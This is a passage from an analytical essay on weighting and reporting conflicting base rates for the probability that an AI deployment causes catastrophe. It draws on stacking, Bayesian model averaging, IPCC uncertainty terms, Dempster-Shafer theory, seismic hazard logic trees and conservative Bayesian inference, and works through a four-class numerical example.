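where pₖᵢ is the probability that model k gave to observation i. The weights can't be negative and have to add up to one. No prior over the models is necessary, and adding a duplicate model doesn't change the combined prediction, whereas in BMA each duplicate brings its own share of prior weight.

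Yao and colleagues compared the methods on simulated regressions. When each of 15 models contained only one of the 15 relevant variables, so that all were wrong, stacking predicted best at nearly every sample size. In another test, where the list included the true model, almost every method found it given enough data. BMA and a method that selects models by the same likelihoods did not, because the priors on the models' parameters had distorted those likelihoods. BMA can therefore do badly even when the true model is on the list, which is the setting it was designed for. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) also cites work in which stacking was more robust than BMA, and suggests that this may be because stacking tests models on left-out data.

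For the record with ten catastrophes in 1,000 releases, stacking can put about 9% of the weight on D and 91% on C. This gives a sensible combined rate of 1 in 100, which matches the record.

For 50 clean releases, however, stacking gives a bad estimate. It chooses the weights that give the highest probability to a record without catastrophes, so it puts all the weight on class A, which has the lowest rate, and estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000. It would do the same after a single clean release, even though the probability A gives that record is only about 0.1% higher than C's. Yao and colleagues warn that stacking is unstable in very small samples, and a record with no failures is an extreme case of that. BMA's priors are hard to justify, but they prevent the class with the lowest rate from getting all the weight before there is evidence for it. Stacking is better suited to parts of a safety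 case with many observed failures, such as the filter that some requests get past.

### One name for two methods

Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson point out in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* that "Bayesian model averaging" now refers to both of the methods in their copying experiment, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which one a climate paper used. The original method is to score each model separately, but some climate researchers since 2005 have scored the ensemble as a whole. Jiang and colleagues used the original method, but they treat several studies by Massoud and colleagues, which scored the whole ensemble, as part of the same family.

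The second method is close to the remedy Minka recommended. The analyst treats every possible set of weights as a hypothesis and uses Bayes' theorem to find which sets are plausible. This requires a prior distribution over sets of weights, and Grusdt and colleagues show that a prior that seems harmless can produce false precision.

They used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for quantities that add up to one. Its concentration parameter α controls how evenly it tends to divide the weight. Setting α = 1 treats every set of weights as equally likely, which sounds neutral. But with 38 models, almost all of those sets divide the weight fairly evenly, so the weighted averages cluster around the plain average. For N models, the standard deviation of the weighted averages is

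(standard deviation of the models) / √(Nα + 1)

With 38 models and α = 1, the prior shrinks the spread to less than a sixth of its original size before the analyst sees any data. With α = 1/N, which Grusdt and colleagues recommend, the prior shrinks the spread to about 71%.

Their warming projections behaved as the formula predicts. With α = 1/N, the range of the unweighted models was 1.26 to 1.56 times as wide as the 90% range from the prior alone. With α = 1, the range was extremely narrow and hardly changed when they added the data. Someone who saw only the final projection might have thought the observations made it precise, when the averaging did. The researchers therefore advise publishing the projection from the prior weights next to the final one, and they stress that the prior needs the most care when there is little data.

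The four-class example has the same problem. With random weights, the average falls between 0.2% and 6.3% nine times out of ten, but none of the four base rates is in that range. If exactly one class is right, the 90% range is certain to miss the true rate. The original form of BMA avoids this problem because it counts the differences between the models' predictions as part of the uncertainty.

### The class that nobody listed

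BMA's weights add up to 100% over the models on the list, so none is left for a model that nobody proposed. Suppose someone fills the obvious gap in the four-class example, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, with a class E that has a rate of 1 in 100, and all five classes get equal priors. Before the analysts look at the releases, adding E lowers the average slightly, from 2.5% to 2.2%. But 50 clean releases have a probability of 61% under E, so the evidence that eliminates D leaves E plausible. After the analysts account for the releases, the average is 0.21% with E instead of 0.053% without it, and the system fails. It passed with the original four classes partly because nobody had listed a rate that was too high to accept but too low for 50 releases to rule out.

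Yao and colleagues would ideally replace a list of separate models with one larger model that includes them all as special cases. The analysts could allow any rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 and spread the prior evenly over the orders of magnitude. After 50 clean releases, the estimated rate is 0.28%, nearly three times the limit. The larger model covers rates between those of the classes, but it doesn't help if the whole approach is mistaken, for example because the analysts misread the accident records or no past technology resembles the new system.

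Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with that possibility. They argue that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability *if the argument is watertight*. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. With S standing for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S)

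The safety case usually reports only P(X | S). If that number is much smaller than the chance of a mistake, it gives little information about the real risk.

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist at a conference in Oxford put the probability of such a disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the physics behind this figure contains a relevant error, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it does. The second term of the formula is then 10⁻¹⁵, which is still tiny but 25 orders of magnitude larger than the physicist's figure. Making the original calculation more precise would have almost no effect on the total.

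In the four-class example, P(X | S) is the 0.053% that BMA gives after 50 clean releases. How much doubt about the argument the case can tolerate depends on how dangerous the system would be if the argument were wrong:

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Largest chance of unsoundness that still meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | any |

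A developer with 95% confidence in the argument, the target Barrett's team used, would narrowly miss the limit in the middle row and miss it by more than a factor of five in the top row.

Neither number in the table can come from the four classes, because the question is what happens if all four are the wrong guide. For the chance of unsoundness, the natural reference class is earlier safety arguments, and the base rate is how often someone later found a serious flaw in them. That rate is only a minimum, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

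## How should the remaining disagreement be reported?

A reader who sees only the estimate of 2.5% can't tell that the four base rates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, or that all four might be poor guides. Climate scientists have long had to explain this kind of disagreement to governments, and the IPCC gives its authors a standard vocabulary for doing so.

### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. One of them, likelihood, expresses probability in words. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

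Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. They have no formula for this step, but more evidence and more agreement should raise the level. Earlier guidance attached numbers to the levels, but the 2010 note removed them and warns against reading confidence as a probability. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings and assign no confidence level.

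Under the note, authors should also be only as precise as their knowledge allows. Someone who knows only the direction of a change should report just that. With more knowledge, authors can give an order of magnitude, then a range, and then, only if their confidence is high or very high, a probability. If the evidence behind the four classes is as thin as it is for real classes, the analysts have to report "limited evidence, low agreement" and cannot present 2.5% as an established probability.

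The likelihood scale is too coarse for a safety limit of 1 in 1,000. It would label a catastrophe "exceptionally unlikely" at the rates from classes A, B and C, but also at a rate of 1 in 100, which is ten times the limit. A safety case therefore needs numbers for the probability, but it could still use the confidence scale.

Anthropic's August report would have been clearer if it had rated probability and confidence separately. The company could have left the probability at "very low" and reported less confidence in it, rather than raising the rating to "low". Readers would then have known which of the two had changed.

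### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave more than 200 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each uncertainty phrase conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when people could look up the definitions. Printing the numerical range next to each phrase helped, and a later study in 24 countries found the same.

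Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how bad the outcome is. They cite Patt and Schrag's *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), an experiment with science students, which found that the IPCC's wording could lead readers to underestimate the probability of severe outcomes. People expect others to exaggerate when the stakes are high, so they discount the words. In a safety case, readers would then think the worst outcomes less likely than the author meant.

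Even IPCC authors don't always keep the confidence and likelihood scales separate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors from several disciplines and found that physical scientists knew the guidance best. Respondents gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". The official definition of a term like "likely" doesn't change with the confidence level, although widening the range is a sensible way to treat weak evidence. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, recounts criticism that authors had applied the framework inconsistently.

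The Seventh Assessment, now under way, may add to the guidance. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop on assessment methods still refers to the 2010 note, but suggests supplementing it with ideas from GRADE, a framework for judging bodies of evidence. The five possible weaknesses GRADE covers are bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and selective publication. Indirectness, such as when a doctor has to treat a child on the basis of trials in adults, is close to the reference class problem. The panel has not endorsed the workshop paper. Governments also failed in October, for the sixth time, to agree when to publish the assessment's reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

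### Six rules for weighted results

Knutti and colleagues end their paper on Arctic sea ice with six requirements for anyone who weights climate models. Each has a counterpart for reference classes:

| Rule for climate models | Rule for reference classes |
|---|---|
| Show unweighted results alongside weighted ones | Print the equal-weight average next to the preferred one |
| Test other diagnostics and measures of distance | Repeat the weighting with another test of skill, such as near misses instead of old technologies |
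| Explain the choice of diagnostics, with physical reasons | Give a causal reason why success on the test should carry over to catastrophes |
| Assess the uncertainty in the observations | Give the number of cases behind each base rate and the treatment of any zeros |
| Try other data sets, periods and ways of averaging the data | Recount with other records, start dates and definitions of a catastrophe |
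| Check whether the choice of metric makes the results overconfident | Hold out technologies with known accident rates and count how often the predicted range contains them |

The number of cases can greatly affect how uncertain a rate is. Class D's rate of 1 in 10 might come from one disaster in ten cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 45%, or from 100 disasters in 1,000 cases, which gives 8% to 12%.

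Knutti and colleagues add that if the results change with any of these choices, the weighting is probably too aggressive. By that test, the analysts should reject the strongest skill weights tried earlier in the four-class example, which lowered the estimate to 0.066%. A developer who published only that figure would break several of the rules.

### Belief and Plausibility

All of this still leads to one preferred estimate. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is a poor way to describe a risk about which people mostly lack knowledge. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

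Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Three different numbers describe the chance of rolling a star:

- Belief, the strength of the evidence in favor, is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star.
- The probability is 1/3, if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.
- Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against, is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank.

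Lohn writes this as a triplet of certainty in the outcome (C), certainty that it won't happen (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. In general,

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can both give a 25% probability of catastrophe and mean very different things, and a policymaker who hears only "25%" from each can't tell them apart. One expert might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves nothing unknown and puts Plausibility at 25%. The other might have [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost no evidence either way and a Plausibility of 99.7%.

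Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics, who gave a probability of 0.1%, and its concerned group, who gave 25%. Both groups could in principle have the same Belief of 0.05%, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the skeptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group. They would then differ only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn concedes that the groups' stated reasons also point to different Beliefs.

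Converting the triplet to a probability is a weak point. The formula C / (C + N) assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part, which is reasonable for a die with half its sides visible but not for an expert who knows 0.4% of what matters. Another common conversion divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which turns the second expert's 25% into 49.9%. A base rate is supposed to tell an expert what to assume about the unknown part, so the triplet shows that a base rate is needed but doesn't supply one.

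### Combining the triplets

To combine two independent experts, the analyst multiplies each share of one expert's triplet by each share of the other's. If both shares support the same outcome, the product goes to that outcome. If one share is ignorance, the product goes to whatever the other supports. If the shares contradict each other, the product counts as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to one, while Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance.

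Lohn works through two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both are certain of safety otherwise, the conflict is

0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

They agree on catastrophe with a product of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. Dempster's rule divides this by 0.71 to get 4.2%, and Yager's leaves it at 3%. The result depends on what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80%:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
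|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, with each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, with each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

If the experts have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests a logarithmic pool of the triplets instead. For the experts who are 30% reliable, this pool gives a Belief of 5.2% and a Plausibility of 75%.

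None of these rules suits conflicting base rates. When no mass is left for ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies the odds, which again gives an absurd figure of 1 in 9 trillion for the four classes. Applying Yager's rule to all four at once gives a Belief of 1 in 10 trillion and a Plausibility of 10.1%. Both rules are meant to combine independent evidence about one event, not rival base rates.

Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who invented fuzzy sets, raised a different objection, which he repeated in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). Suppose one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% certain that it's concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis they both allow, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and assigns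 the tumor a probability of 100%, although both doctors thought it very improbable.

Rolf Haenni replied in *Shedding New Light on Zadeh's Criticism of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2005) that the conclusion follows if both doctors are completely reliable, because the first has ruled out concussion and the second meningitis, leaving only a tumor. If that seems absurd, the mistake was to trust the doctors completely. The arithmetic supports this reply. If each doctor is 99% reliable and the remaining 1% counts as ignorance, the Belief in a tumor falls from 100% to 1.5%, with about 49% each for meningitis and concussion. Yager's rule also avoids the false certainty, but it assigns 99.99% to ignorance, which loses the doctors' agreement that a tumor is improbable.

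Publishing the amount of conflict would give readers little warning of disagreement about rare events. Classes A and C give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of 100, but the conflict between them is only 0.1% because both probabilities are close to zero.

### Ranges and mere possibilities

A probability interval is easier to explain. For the die, it runs from 1/6 to 4/6, the same values as Belief and Plausibility, although Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility may no longer bound the probability after someone combines conflicting sources. In the four-class example, an analyst who won't commit to any weights can report only the full range, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. If the analysts agree to give D between 0.5% and 5% of the weight and split the rest equally among the other three classes, the range narrows to 0.087%–0.54%. This range is more informative because the reader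 can see which disagreement about weights produces it.

Plausibility is a harsh standard for a safety case. Suppose the analysts admit a 5% chance that none of the four classes is the right guide, and treat that 5% as complete ignorance. Belief is then 2.4% and Plausibility 7.4%. Even if every listed class had a rate of zero, Plausibility would be 5%, or fifty times the limit of 1 in 1,000. No developer could meet that limit without claiming to be at least 99.9% sure that one of the listed classes is the right guide.

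Some philosophers of science would not give probabilities in such cases. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, argue that the theory and evidence in climate science mostly don't justify probability distributions, and prefer statements about what is possible. On this view, a spread of model results shows some of the ways the climate could develop, but is little evidence of how likely each is. Gregor Betz similarly separates possibilities that scientists have shown to be consistent with what they know, those they have ruled out, and those they have not yet been able to place in either group. In *Are climate models credible worlds?* (2015), Betz asks whether models can establish even a possibility, since they contain assumptions known to be false.

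For the four-class example, a report of this kind would state that nobody has ruled out a risk of 1 in 10. That is useful to know and doesn't overstate what the analysts can support, but nobody has ruled out 1 in 2 either, and the same statement would apply to almost any new system. The report would also stay the same if D's weight fell from 25% to 1%, even though the estimated risk would fall from 2.5% to 0.14%.

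### Why give a single number as well

An analyst can compare a single probability directly with a risk limit, update it with Bayes' theorem, or add it to the risks from other systems. Decision rules exist for ranges too, but each requires a further choice, such as how much weight to give the worst case.

A single probability can also be scored. If a developer gives probabilities for many events, such as filter failures or delays in taking a model offline, reviewers can later check how accurate they were. A range is harder to score fairly, and someone who always reports a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1 can never be wrong. Scoring won't help with the probability of a catastrophe itself, because there are too few outcomes. Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility might be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them, but defends them mainly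 as a better way to think and communicate about risk.

That seems a good reason to add information to the single number, but a weak reason to withhold the number. A decision-maker who gets only a range will probably pick a number from it without telling anyone how. The developer should publish the linear pool, the range, and a plain statement about the quality of the evidence. The reader still needs to know how much the result depends on a disputed weight.

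### The break-even weight

The break-even weight is the weight on one reference class at which the combined estimate just reaches the safety limit. For class D, let w be its weight and share the rest equally among A, B and C, whose average rate is

m = (0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.001) / 3 = 0.00037

The linear pool reaches the limit of 0.001 when

0.1w + 0.00037(1 − w) = 0.001

w = (0.001 − 0.00037) / (0.1 − 0.00037) = 0.00063 / 0.09963 ≈ 0.0063

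The break-even weight is therefore 0.63%, or about 1 in 158. Equal weighting gives D forty times as much.

Reviewers who would give D a weight of 2%, 10% or 25% don't have to settle their differences, because the system fails at all three. To approve it, a reviewer has to be about 99.4% sure that D is the wrong guide. Barrett's team doubted that anyone could be about that confident in a claim about the future.

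D's break-even weight also depends on how the other classes share the remaining weight. It is 0.99% if the rest all goes to A, and zero if the rest all goes to C, because the estimate is then at the limit before D is given any weight. So anyone who gives D 1% or more must conclude that the risk is over the limit, however they divide the rest.

With the logarithmic pool, D's break-even weight would be 33%, about fifty times higher. Developers who publish a break-even weight must therefore state which averaging rule they used, or a reader could take 33% as a sign that the case is robust.

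### A one-page disclosure

The analysts can put the whole calculation on one page. For the four-class example, it would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probability that this deployment leads to a catastrophe is no higher than 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Classes and base rates | A: 1 in 100,000. B: 1 in 10,000. C: 1 in 1,000. D: 1 in 10 |
| Excluded classes | None. The analysts found no causal reason to drop D. Without D, the arithmetic mean would be 0.037% |
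| Weights | 25% each, because no record exists that could justify other weights |
| Dependence | No known overlap. If A and B shared one vote, the arithmetic mean would be 3.4% and the geometric mean of odds 0.15% |
| Main estimate (arithmetic mean) | 2.5%, or 25 times the limit |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.058%, below the limit |
| Range of base rates | 0.001% to 10% |
| Break-even weight for D | 0.63% with the arithmetic mean and the rest shared equally |
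| Quality of the evidence | Limited evidence, low agreement |
| Chance that no listed class is the right guide | Not estimated, and not included in the figures above |

A real disclosure would also state the number of cases in each class and the source of the records. The developer should commit to the main averaging rule before anyone calculates the results. Otherwise, the developer could report both averages and rely on whichever one passes.

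The entry for excluded classes can't list a class that nobody proposed, so an outside reviewer should be able to add one. If a reviewer adds class E from the previous section, with a rate of 1 in 100, the equally weighted average of the four classes other than D is 0.28%, and the system fails even if D gets no weight.

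## What should be decided when the classes fall on both sides of the safety limit?

In the four-class example, classes A, B and C meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, and class D exceeds it a hundredfold. Someone who reads the disclosure still has to approve or refuse the deployment, so they need a rule for making that decision from the four rates.

### Four rules, two verdicts

The decision-maker could compare the weighted mean with the limit, or require every class the analysts kept to pass. A more lenient rule would require only classes with a stated share of the weight to pass. They could also agree on a plausible set of classes or weights and act on the worst estimate it produces.

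| Rule | Result with equal weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The weighted mean must pass | 2.5% | Refuse |
| Every retained class must pass | D fails | Refuse |
| Classes with 75% of the weight must pass | 75% pass | Approve |
| Classes with 84% of the weight must pass | 75% pass | Refuse |
| Worst estimate, if only A, B and C are plausible | 0.1% | Approve, with no margin |
| Worst estimate, if D's weight is between 0.5% and 5% | 0.54% | Refuse |

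Suppose that deploying the system brings 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm. A risk of 1 in 1,000 then cancels the benefit. On average, approval gains 0.99 units if class A gives the right rate, 0.9 if B does and nothing if C does, but it loses 99 if D does. A mistaken approval can therefore lose about 100 times as much as the worst mistaken refusal.

Suppose a decision-maker faces 100 decisions like this one, and each class is right in 25 of them. Under the mean rule, they refuse all 100 and give up 50 deployments that were worth having. Under the 75% rule, they approve all 100 and should expect two or three catastrophes. The 75% rule does so badly because it counts only whether a class fails, not by how much, so D would count the same at 1 in 900 as at 1 in 2.

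Requiring every class to pass leads to refusal, as using the mean does, but it is too strict if D becomes very improbable. If D's weight fell to 0.1%, approval would gain about half a unit on average, and this rule would still forbid it. The result of acting on the worst estimate in a set depends on who chooses the set. Leaving D out has the same result as the 75% rule, while including it means D alone can block approval.

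If the weights are right and the limit reflects the real trade-off, the mean rule has the lowest expected loss. The objections to it are mostly about the weights.

### How seismologists weight rival models

Engineers who design nuclear plants need to know how often shaking at a site will exceed a given level. Large earthquakes are rare, so the engineers rely on models, which disagree. Since Kulkarni and colleagues introduced the method in 1984, analysts have arranged these models on a logic tree. One set of branches might hold two models of where earthquakes start, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The next set might hold two models of how strongly the ground shakes, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each path through the tree is weighted by the product of the weights along it, such as 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and produces a hazard curve, which shows how many times a year the shaking should exceed each level.

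The weights come from experts, and relying on them caused problems in the United States around 1990. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, describe two large studies of the same plants, one by an industry institute and one by a national laboratory. The studies produced similar median hazard curves, but the laboratory's experts were much less certain, and the wider spread made its mean hazard significantly higher. The two studies could therefore support different designs.

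The response was a procedure named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published it in 1997. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the current version in NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). It has four levels of increasing effort. In a level 3 study, the work goes roughly like this:

1. A team of experts collects the relevant data and models, and holds a workshop to find gaps.
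2. At a second workshop, the authors of rival models defend them against one another and answer the team's questions.
3. The team builds a logic tree and writes down a technical reason for every weight and every exclusion.
4. At a third workshop, the team defends its preliminary tree before a panel of independent reviewers.
5. The team revises the tree, and the panel confirms in a closing letter that it followed the procedure.

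Team members must act as impartial judges, even if they have published a model of their own. They should represent the best estimate, the shape of the uncertainty around it and its outer limits, using only technically defensible interpretations. NRC tells them not to give an indefensible model a low weight just to include everyone's ideas, partly because such a model can have unforeseen effects on the result. In the four-class example, a token weight of 1% on D is enough to fail the system.

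A company that has already chosen a reactor design knows how much shaking the design can withstand, and its experts may come to favour models that put the hazard below that level. NRC therefore also suggests that early calculations show only relative results, so that the experts can see which disagreements matter without learning whether the plant would pass. This precaution would suit AI developers well.

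NRC concedes that no quantitative test can show whether a team has captured the full range of defensible views. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared thirty studies, most of them for nuclear sites, and found that the SSHAC level had little effect on how much uncertainty a study reported. Level 3 studies resembled one another slightly more than studies that had not used the procedure, which is modest evidence that the procedure makes results more consistent but no evidence that it makes them more accurate. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, argue that objective testing has never validated this type of analysis. A regulator can therefore use the procedure to see where the weights came from, but not to establish that they are right.

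### The mean or a percentile

Once the tree is finished, somebody has to choose a level of shaking for the design. British and American regulators do this differently.

In Britain, a nuclear plant has to withstand the earthquake shaking that, on a conservative estimate, it should meet no more than once in 10,000 years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to take the 84th percentile as a starting point. At that level of shaking, models with 84% of the weight put the frequency at 1 in 10,000 a year or less, so this is a form of the rule that a stated share of the weight must pass. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Underpinning the UK Nuclear Design Basis Criterion for Naturally Occurring External Hazards* (2020) explains that regulators did not choose a rarer event because estimates for such events are so uncertain that they could distort the picture of risk and unbalance the plant's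 design.

The American guide, NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), uses mean hazard curves and sets a level between those for annual probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, according to a research specification on Contracts Finder, the British government's procurement site.

For a given frequency, the 84th percentile is usually stricter than the mean. In most of the thirty studies, the 84th percentile was about 1.3 to 1.8 times the median shaking, and the mean was at most 1.5 times the median. But Aldama-Bustos and Douglas note that the mean often rises to the 84th percentile as events get rarer, because a few pessimistic models contribute a growing share of it. Base rates for AI catastrophe differ much more than these models do, so the mean can easily exceed the 84th percentile. If D has between 0.63% and 16% of the weight,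 the system passes at the 84th percentile but fails on the mean.

A review by the US National Academies contains a good argument for the mean. In its example, seismologists replace a simple model, in which earthquakes occur at random across an area, with a detailed one that has many uncertain faults. They know little about the faults, so the mean hazard stays about the same, but the percentiles move a long way. The same thing can happen with base rates. Suppose the analysts replace D's rate of 1 in 10 with an even chance that the rate is 1 in 5 or zero. They have learned nothing, and the overall mean is still 2.5%. But the share of the weight that passes rises from 75% to 87.5%, so the system now meets the 84% rule.

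The argument against using the mean is that a few branches can control it. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, a set of results from the 2023 US hazard model, warns that outlier branches can dominate the average and maps the places where this may have happened. That is a good reason to examine those branches closely, but not to ignore them, because a small chance of a very high hazard is part of the risk.

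This stems from a disagreement about what the weights mean. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva write that practitioners interpret the results of logic trees in two irreconcilable ways, one of which treats the mean as the hazard. That reading fits best if the weights are probabilities, which requires exactly one branch of the tree to be right. *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008) casts doubt on whether real trees meet this condition. It also suggests averaging the levels of shaking at a fixed frequency instead of averaging the frequencies, which can give a different design. Suppose two equally weighted models put the once-in-10,000-years shaking at 0.1 g and 0.4 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), and doubling the shaking makes it four times rarer in both. Averaging the levels gives 0.25 g, while averaging the frequencies gives 0.29 g.

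Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, also applies some criteria that don't depend on the percentile. It expects a nuclear power plant to withstand earthquake shaking of at least 0.1 g, whatever the analysis shows. It also accepts that nobody has the data to calculate a frequency below 1 in 10 million a year for a fault breaking the surface under a plant. It treats that hazard as insignificant if a thorough investigation of the site finds no sign of such movement in current geological conditions. An AI regulator could similarly require certain safeguards for every powerful model, even those whose base rates look reassuring.

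### Higher stakes, wider sets

The mean and the percentile both apply one standard to every decision, however much is at stake. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) propose a method that requires more important decisions to rely on a wider set of models. They adapt it from decision theorist Brian Hill's "confidence approach" and illustrate it with hurricane insurance.

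Insurers have the same difficulty as seismologists. The main database of hurricanes that have hit the US Atlantic coast lists about 300 storms, a third of them major, and at most 120 years of the record are usable. British rules require an insurer to hold enough capital that it should fail no more than once in 200 years. One modeling firm averages 13 models, some of which contradict one another. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes double it.

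In the worked example, an insurer sells one policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten invented models put the probability between 0.61% and 0.92%. The method has five steps:

1. **Build nested ranges.** Start with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.70%, and add the others in order of their scores. The range grows to 0.70–0.71%, then 0.68–0.71%, and finally 0.61–0.92%.
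2. **Group the ranges by confidence.** A wider range is a safer claim. The insurer assigns low confidence to ranges built from one to four models, medium to five to eight, and high to nine or ten.
3. **Rate the stakes.** This policy is the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so the stakes are 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. **Look up the confidence required.** The insurer decided beforehand that stakes between 0.6 and 0.9 call for medium confidence. The narrowest range at that level is 0.68–0.76%.
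5. **Apply a decision rule to the range.** The example uses "maxmin", which means choosing the option with the best worst case. For an insurer the worst case is the highest probability, 0.76%.

The price has to cover the expected payout plus $5,000 for the cost of holding capital, which comes to $5,760. Using the weighted average of 0.72% would give $5,720, and a cautious underwriter who doubled that average would charge $6,440. If the stakes were higher, the insurer would need high confidence and would have to use 0.91%, which would raise the price to $5,910.

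Roussos and colleagues argue that this is better than doubling the average because the insurer can explain where the extra caution came from and apply it consistently. The scores also matter less, since they only determine the order of the models. But the insurer still has to choose the confidence levels and the cutoffs for the stakes. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley (2025) sees the size of the set as the central problem, because most theories of decision under uncertainty take it as given. A different choice changes the price by only a few percent in the hurricane example, but it can reverse the decision in the four-class example.

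Suppose the analysts could defend class B as the best guide, followed by A and C, whose rates are nearest to B's, and then D. If the stakes were low or moderate, they could rely on B alone, or on A to C, and the system would pass. If a catastrophe were possible, they would need to use the highest level, which includes D, and the system would fail.

The analysts have no record that shows which class is best. For such cases, Roussos and colleagues recommend using the whole range of the models and treating even that with low confidence. A high-stakes decision then needs a range wider than any the models support, at the extreme from 0 to 1. Such a wide range would block every dangerous technology without a long record, so for AI catastrophe the method mostly identifies what evidence is missing. It should be more useful for lower-stakes claims, such as how long a model would stay offline after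 a fault.

### The worst prior that fits

Software engineers have a related method, conservative Bayesian inference, for systems that have not failed yet. The usual Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend one. In the conservative version, the analyst states only the few well-supported beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the worst answer among those consistent with them. The approach goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues. Strigini, Zhao and others have since extended it, including to road tests of autonomous vehicles.

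Suppose a reviewer of the AI system can defend a single belief, a 90% probability that the rate of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or lower. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000. Before any evidence, it puts the other 10% on a rate of 100%, so the estimate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.0%

To meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 on that belief alone, the reviewer would have to be 99.91% sure.

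Now add the 50 earlier releases without a catastrophe, and again treat them as independent and fully comparable. A rate of 100% is impossible after even one clean release. If the doubtful 10% is on some other rate *q*, the updated estimate is

(0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.9999⁵⁰ + 0.1 × q × (1 − q)⁵⁰) / (0.9 × 0.9999⁵⁰ + 0.1 × (1 − q)⁵⁰)

The worst value of *q* is about 1 in 49, because a very high value would have shown up in the record and a very low one does little harm. This value gives an estimate of 0.088%, and the system passes narrowly. With 80% confidence instead of 90%, the estimate is 0.18% and the system fails. If the 50 releases count as only five comparable cases, the estimate is 0.72% and the system fails even with 90% confidence.

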